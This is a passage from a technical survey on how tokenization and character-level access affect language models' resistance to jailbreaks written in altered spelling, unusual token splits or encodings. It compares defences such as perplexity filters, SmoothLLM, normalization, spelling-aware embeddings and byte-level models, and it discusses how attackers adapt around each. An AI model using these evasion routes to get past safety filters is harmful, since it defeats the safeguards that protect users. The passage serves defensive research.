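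That explanation fits the idea that safety training covers unusual text poorly, but the result for Phi-4 is weak evidence. The increase has a p-value of about 0.03, and with 30 combinations of models and defences, chance alone would likely produce one or two differences of that size. The attack success rate on Phi-4 also fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter, although the perplexity test flagged nothing. A secondary rule in that filter may have contributed, but the rate may also vary a lot between runs. The finding that SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection against fluent prompts is better supported.

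### Splitting or rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues also proposed retokenization, which changes the tokens but not the characters. One method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some merge rules. In the earlier toy vocabulary, skipping the rule that joins e and s would turn "lowest" from low + est into low + e + s + t. The defence assumes that an attack string depends on particular tokens and that the model can still read ordinary words in smaller pieces.

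In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the second assumption held fairly well for Qwen-2.5-7B but less well for OLMo-2-7B. Retokenization can't repair altered characters, and it also breaks the unaltered words into unusual pieces. This could weaken refusal if refusal depends on familiar tokens.

A defence can also have a model rewrite the prompt in its own words. A model that can read an altered word may write it in standard spelling, so rewriting could act as a flexible form of normalization. Jain and colleagues found that rewriting can worsen answers to ordinary prompts, and they recommend it mainly for prompts that a detector has flagged.

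Rewriting has also failed as a defence for AI-text detectors. When Shill and Nandi scored five paraphrases of each text instead of the text itself, the AUC of one detector fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The paraphrases had replaced the original author's style with the paraphrasing model's. This result probably doesn't apply to safety filters, because a good paraphrase preserves the harmful meaning they are meant to detect.

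### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows which defence is in place can look for inputs that violate its assumption. Researchers have tested only some of the defences against such attackers.

| Defence | How an attacker could adapt | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Use characters or encodings that the program doesn't convert | Fixed alterations only |
| Characters per token | Alter fewer words | Fixed encodings only |
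| Perplexity filter | Write more probable text | Adapted search strings mostly failed; fluent prompts passed |
| SmoothLLM | Use a request that survives noise | Adapted search strings gained nothing; fluent prompts often worked on weaker models |

Robey and colleagues found that strings optimized against SmoothLLM were no stronger than strings optimized against an undefended model, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this result. SmoothLLM's random changes make automatic search difficult, but an attacker who writes prompts by hand doesn't need the search. Pratap and colleagues didn't adapt their prompts to the defences, so their results probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

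Normalization has the same problem, but with an open-ended set of alterations to undo. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on the security of payments by AI agents, describes an input scanner that detects lookalikes, invisible characters and full-width letters but needs an extra decoding step for Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. An attacker can also apply one encoding on top of another. The paper suggests decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning every version, but its tests did not cover layered encodings.

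Using several defences together could make it harder for attackers to adapt, because the ways around them partly conflict. Altering only a few words keeps the number of characters per token high, but leaves more ordinary words for the guard to read. Altering many words in ways that normalization can't undo lowers that number by producing many short tokens. But fluent requests in ordinary spelling avoid both filters, so the guard and the main model still have to recognize what is being requested.

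## Teaching models the characters directly

Filters repair text before it reaches the model, but developers can also change the model itself to give it better access to characters. They can put spellings into the embeddings, train on spelling exercises, vary the tokenization during training, or replace the vocabulary with bytes.

### Adding spelling to the embedding

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* combines a token's usual embedding **e**(*t*) with vectors for the bytes of its spelling. An English letter takes one byte, so "straw" has five. The model learns one vector **b** for each of the 256 byte values, and the new embedding is

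**e**_bee(*t*) = ½ × [ **e**(*t*) + (1/*α*) × Σ rotate(**b**ᵢ, *i*) ], summed over the token's first 16 bytes

The constant *α* keeps the two parts about equally large. The rotation turns each byte's vector by angles that depend on the byte's place *i* in the token. Without the rotation, "listen" and "silent" would get the same sum. The number of tokens stays the same, so the method adds almost no computation.

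The researchers trained models of 44 to 816 million parameters with and without the spellings, using the same data. Across these sizes, the spellings reduced the error on held-out text by about as much as 8% more computation would have. The table gives the losses they report for two of the sizes.

| Model | Training text | Loss, ordinary | Loss, with spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 million | Standard amount | 3.392 | 3.367 |
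| 106 million | Ten times as much | 3.172 | 3.151 |
| 816 million | Standard amount | 2.912 | 2.897 |

The largest model's accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version ever spelled a word backwards correctly. Both wrote it forwards instead, so having the letters in the embedding did not teach the model to reverse them.

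### Why a similar attempt in 2021 found no benefit

When Itzhak and Levy started a model from embeddings that already encoded spelling, the advantage disappeared within 1,000 training steps. One difference from the 2026 method is that they supplied the spelling only at the start, so training could overwrite it, while the 2026 method adds the spelling every time the model reads a token.

But the 2026 results suggest that correct spelling contributes little to the lower loss. The researchers trained several variants of the 816-million model:

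| Variant | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Correct spelling | 2.897 |
| Correct letters without positions | 2.899 |
| Spelling of another, random token | 2.901 |
| First character only | 2.907 |

With the wrong spellings, the model kept 0.011 of the 0.015 gain, so correct spelling accounts for only about 0.004. The rest must have another source, perhaps the extra vectors that many tokens share. Itzhak and Levy's two models differed by up to 0.01 after the first 1,000 steps, so their experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.004. The two studies' results may therefore not conflict, though the comparison is rough because they used different data and prediction tasks.

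Spelling itself is a more likely cause of the better letter counting, although for the variant with wrong spellings the researchers report only the loss. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and letter tasks, which provide little evidence about how it affects the handling of altered text and none about refusals.

### Practising spelling backwards

In *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add exercises to a model's training without changing its design. In their method, Token Internal Position Awareness, the model lists a token's characters with their positions, starting from the end. For "girl" it writes 4: l, 3: r, 2: i, 1: g. This order makes the model state the token's length before it writes any letters, whereas if it counted upwards it would need to know the length only at the end.

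The exercises can cover every readable token in the vocabulary. This coverage matters because in Liu and colleagues' experiment, T5 learned the spellings of the tokens it practised but hardly improved on others.

Xu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Chinese spelling correction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to find each wrong character in a sentence, give its position and supply the right character. In the table, a position counts as correct if it holds the character the model names as wrong.

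| Training | Correct positions (%) | Sentences entirely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction examples only | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| With exercises on tokens | 84.7 | 70.7 |
| With exercises extended to whole sentences | 87.5 | 72.4 |

The exercises improved the positions the model gave much more than its corrections. In the ordinary version of the task, where the model rewrites the sentence without giving positions, backward exercises raised the F1 score for corrected characters from 72.1 to 74.6, and forward exercises raised it to 73.1.

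The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose far more, from 41.4 to 64.7, but probably because the comparison model did unusually poorly on that one test. On seven other collections of misspelled text, the 1.5-billion model averaged 42.6 without the exercises and 42.5 with them, while the 7-billion model improved from 50.6 to 52.8.

Xu and colleagues also added spelling exercises for every token in the vocabulary to the general instruction training of Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.6% at counting a character's occurrences and from 9.3% to 18.7% at counting distinct characters. Scores on most general benchmarks changed little.

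Spelling correction involves altered text, but it rewards a model for noticing errors. Xu and colleagues did not test robustness, which means giving the same response despite errors, on either ordinary questions or requests that a model should refuse.

### Showing the same word in different splits

Sims and colleagues found that varying the tokenization during pretraining helped small models learn word games. They also trained models to add multi-digit numbers. The model trained on varied splits reached near-perfect accuracy, even when the question was split by methods not used in training. A model trained on single characters also learned to add, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the digits were grouped into larger tokens.

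Steger and colleagues tested tolerance to unusual splits more thoroughly. After ordinary fine-tuning on word games, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters answered 94.0% of questions correctly with standard tokens and 64.2% with random splits of the same questions. Fine-tuning on heavily varied splits removed this drop. They then searched for the splits that most favoured a wrong answer. These splits lowered the accuracy of the model with ordinary fine-tuning to 6.1%, while a model fine-tuned on evenly sampled splits still scored 69.6%.

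Sampling splits evenly matters because Sims and colleagues' method splits a token in two and then may split the pieces again. It can't produce re + vol + ution if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution" as an intermediate step. Training with this method therefore leaves out some splits that an attacker could use.

It also matters when in training the splits are varied. In a model with 50 million parameters, varying them in pretraining raised accuracy overall, but accuracy still fell as the splits became more unusual. It fell much less when the splits were varied in fine-tuning. Without any further training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 72.3% to 80.7% on split-up word games when the ten worked examples in its prompt were split up too. Gains on general benchmarks were smaller.

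These tests kept the characters the same, so they show robustness to unusual tokens but not to typos or lookalike characters. The tests also scored answers to questions, not refusals. Steger and colleagues cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who found that some alternative splits of a request can get past a model's safety training. The obvious next step is to test whether varied fine-tuning would prevent this.

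### Reading bytes in groups

A byte-level model reads text as bytes instead of words and word pieces. It can encode a given text in only one way, so an attacker can't choose an unusual split. The drawback is that its inputs are longer, since English text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens. Several designs therefore group the bytes inside the model.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, group them by how predictable they are. A small model estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of each possible next byte *v*, and the uncertainty is

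*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*)

A new group starts wherever *H* exceeds a threshold. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" forms a group of its own. The "e" starts another, which runs to the end of the name because the remaining letters are easy to predict. A small encoder turns each group into one vector, a large network processes these vectors, and a small decoder converts the result back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation and runs once per group, so longer groups reduce the total. With groups averaging eight bytes, generating text takes nearly 50% less computation than with a standard tokenizer.

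Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns its groups along with everything else. It computes a vector **q** from the current byte's hidden state and a vector **k** from the previous one, and starts a new group when

½ × (1 − cos(**q**, **k**)) ≥ 0.5

If the vectors point in similar directions, the value is near 0 and the group continues. H-Net mostly learns to place boundaries at spaces. A two-stage version combines these groups into larger units, like the phrase "such as".

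Both papers tested robustness on HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most plausible of four endings for a passage. The tests changed capitalization, dropped or repeated letters, and put spaces between letters.

| Model | Original text (%) | Altered text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token model, 8 billion parameters | 79.1 | 56.9 |
| Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, 16 times the data | 80.7 | 64.3 |
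| Token model, 1.3 billion | 58.0 | 32.3 |
| H-Net with two stages, 1.6 billion | 62.2 | 40.9 |

The byte models were clearly more robust than token models trained with similar resources. When the text was altered, H-Net kept 43% of its lead over guessing, compared with 22% for the token model. But Llama 3.1, a token model trained on far more text, matched the Byte Latent Transformer's average, although Pagnoni and colleagues write that their byte model did better. H-Net's advantage depended on how the text was altered. It scored 61.7% on text in capitals, compared with 43.0% for the token model, but had no advantage when the capitals were separated by spaces (31.1% against 31.6%).

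*H-Net++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025) adapted the design to Persian, which uses an invisible character inside some words. They report 53% better robustness when this character is corrupted. A filter that deletes invisible characters would damage such text.

### Letter skills and the cost of grouping

On CUTE, the spelling and editing benchmark, the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1%, compared with 27.5% for a token model trained on the same amount of text. It spelled words almost perfectly (99.9%) but inserted letters correctly only 7.6% of the time, no better than the token model. The real overall gap is probably smaller, because the token model scored zero on yes-or-no questions about whether a word contains a given letter. Guessing should earn some points on these, so the token model probably failed to answer in the required form.

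Grouping itself may weaken letter skills. Edman and Fraser (2026) trained several designs with roughly 400 million parameters on English text in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. They then trained each one further, either on letter exercises alone or on a mix of 99% general text and 1% letter exercises. The table gives speeds relative to the design that works on bytes throughout.

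| Design | CUTE, exercises alone (%) | CUTE, 1% exercises (%) | Training speed | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer works on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Byte layers spread among word layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Long block of word layers, as in the Byte Latent Transformer | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 | 3.62 |

When letter exercises were rare, the design most like the Byte Latent Transformer did worse than a model using ordinary tokens. Spreading out the byte layers gave much better results at the same speed. In smaller models, performance depended most on whether attention could reach individual bytes. After training only on letter tasks, a model with attention on bytes and most of the MLPs on words scored 64.0%, while one with the roles reversed scored 1.4%. This fits Hiraoka and Inui's finding that a model attends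 back to the word as it spells.

Training on letter exercises can help a model more than switching it from tokens to bytes. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model with grouping, and its CUTE score rose from 56.9% to 78.6%. But the extra training data included letter exercises, and the ordinary Olmo model reached 72.9% when trained on the same data. The switch to bytes therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 22 points gained.

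Models that read bytes without grouping them do best on letter tasks. In *Byte Language Models*, such models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters scored over 99% on CUTE, while token models scored 70% to 81%. Such high scores from small models suggest that their training included similar tasks, since Edman and Fraser's byte model, trained with few such exercises, scored only 55.8%. Token models still predicted text better for the same training computation. Developers may be able to narrow this gap by training byte models to imitate token models. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that one byte model trained this way, with about 1 billion parameters, eventually outperformed its token counterpart, using about 31% more computation on the same data.

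The largest test of plain bytes is a conversion of Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang and colleagues deleted every multi-byte token from its vocabulary, kept the 256 single bytes and some special markers, and trained it further. The model's CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0% without thinking, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% with thinking. The converted model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. It also lost knowledge attached to the old tokens, and its accuracy at picking a Chinese character with the same pronunciation as another fell from 96.5% to 57.5%.

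### Why access to characters doesn't guarantee refusal

A byte-level model still has to combine bytes into words. In *Byte Language Models*, attention in the middle layers concentrated on positions near the ends of words, where the model seems to collect information about the preceding letters. Unusual characters could disrupt this step, as they can disrupt word recovery in a token model. Bytes also don't encode the shapes of characters, so lookalike letters would remain a problem.

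Even if a model can interpret an altered request, it may not refuse it. Sims and colleagues' addition test shows that a model can learn a skill from single characters and fail to apply it to another form of the same input. Refusal could fail to carry over in the same way if safety training covers only ordinary spelling.

Changing how a model reads can also weaken behaviour it learned late in training. After Zhang and colleagues converted their model to read bytes, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 81.9% to 76.2% with thinking turned off, but held steady with thinking turned on. They suspect part of the drop came from the lack of instruction training after the conversion. They didn't test refusals, which developers also teach late in training and would need to recheck after a conversion.

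Better access to characters could make the safety problem worse for a while. In the earlier invented example, the intermediate model mishandled 32% of altered harmful requests. If better access raised the share of requests it understood from 80% to 98%, but it still refused only 60% of those, it would mishandle 39%.

The evidence from fine-tuning suggests that varying the spelling and tokenization of the safety examples themselves would be a more direct remedy. Steger and colleagues got most of their robustness by varying the data for the task they tested. In Klerings and colleagues' experiment, varying the grammar of safety examples also made refusal more robust, but weakened refusal of plain commands. A test of varied spelling would therefore need to measure refusals on both ordinary and altered text, and check that the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests that contain typos.
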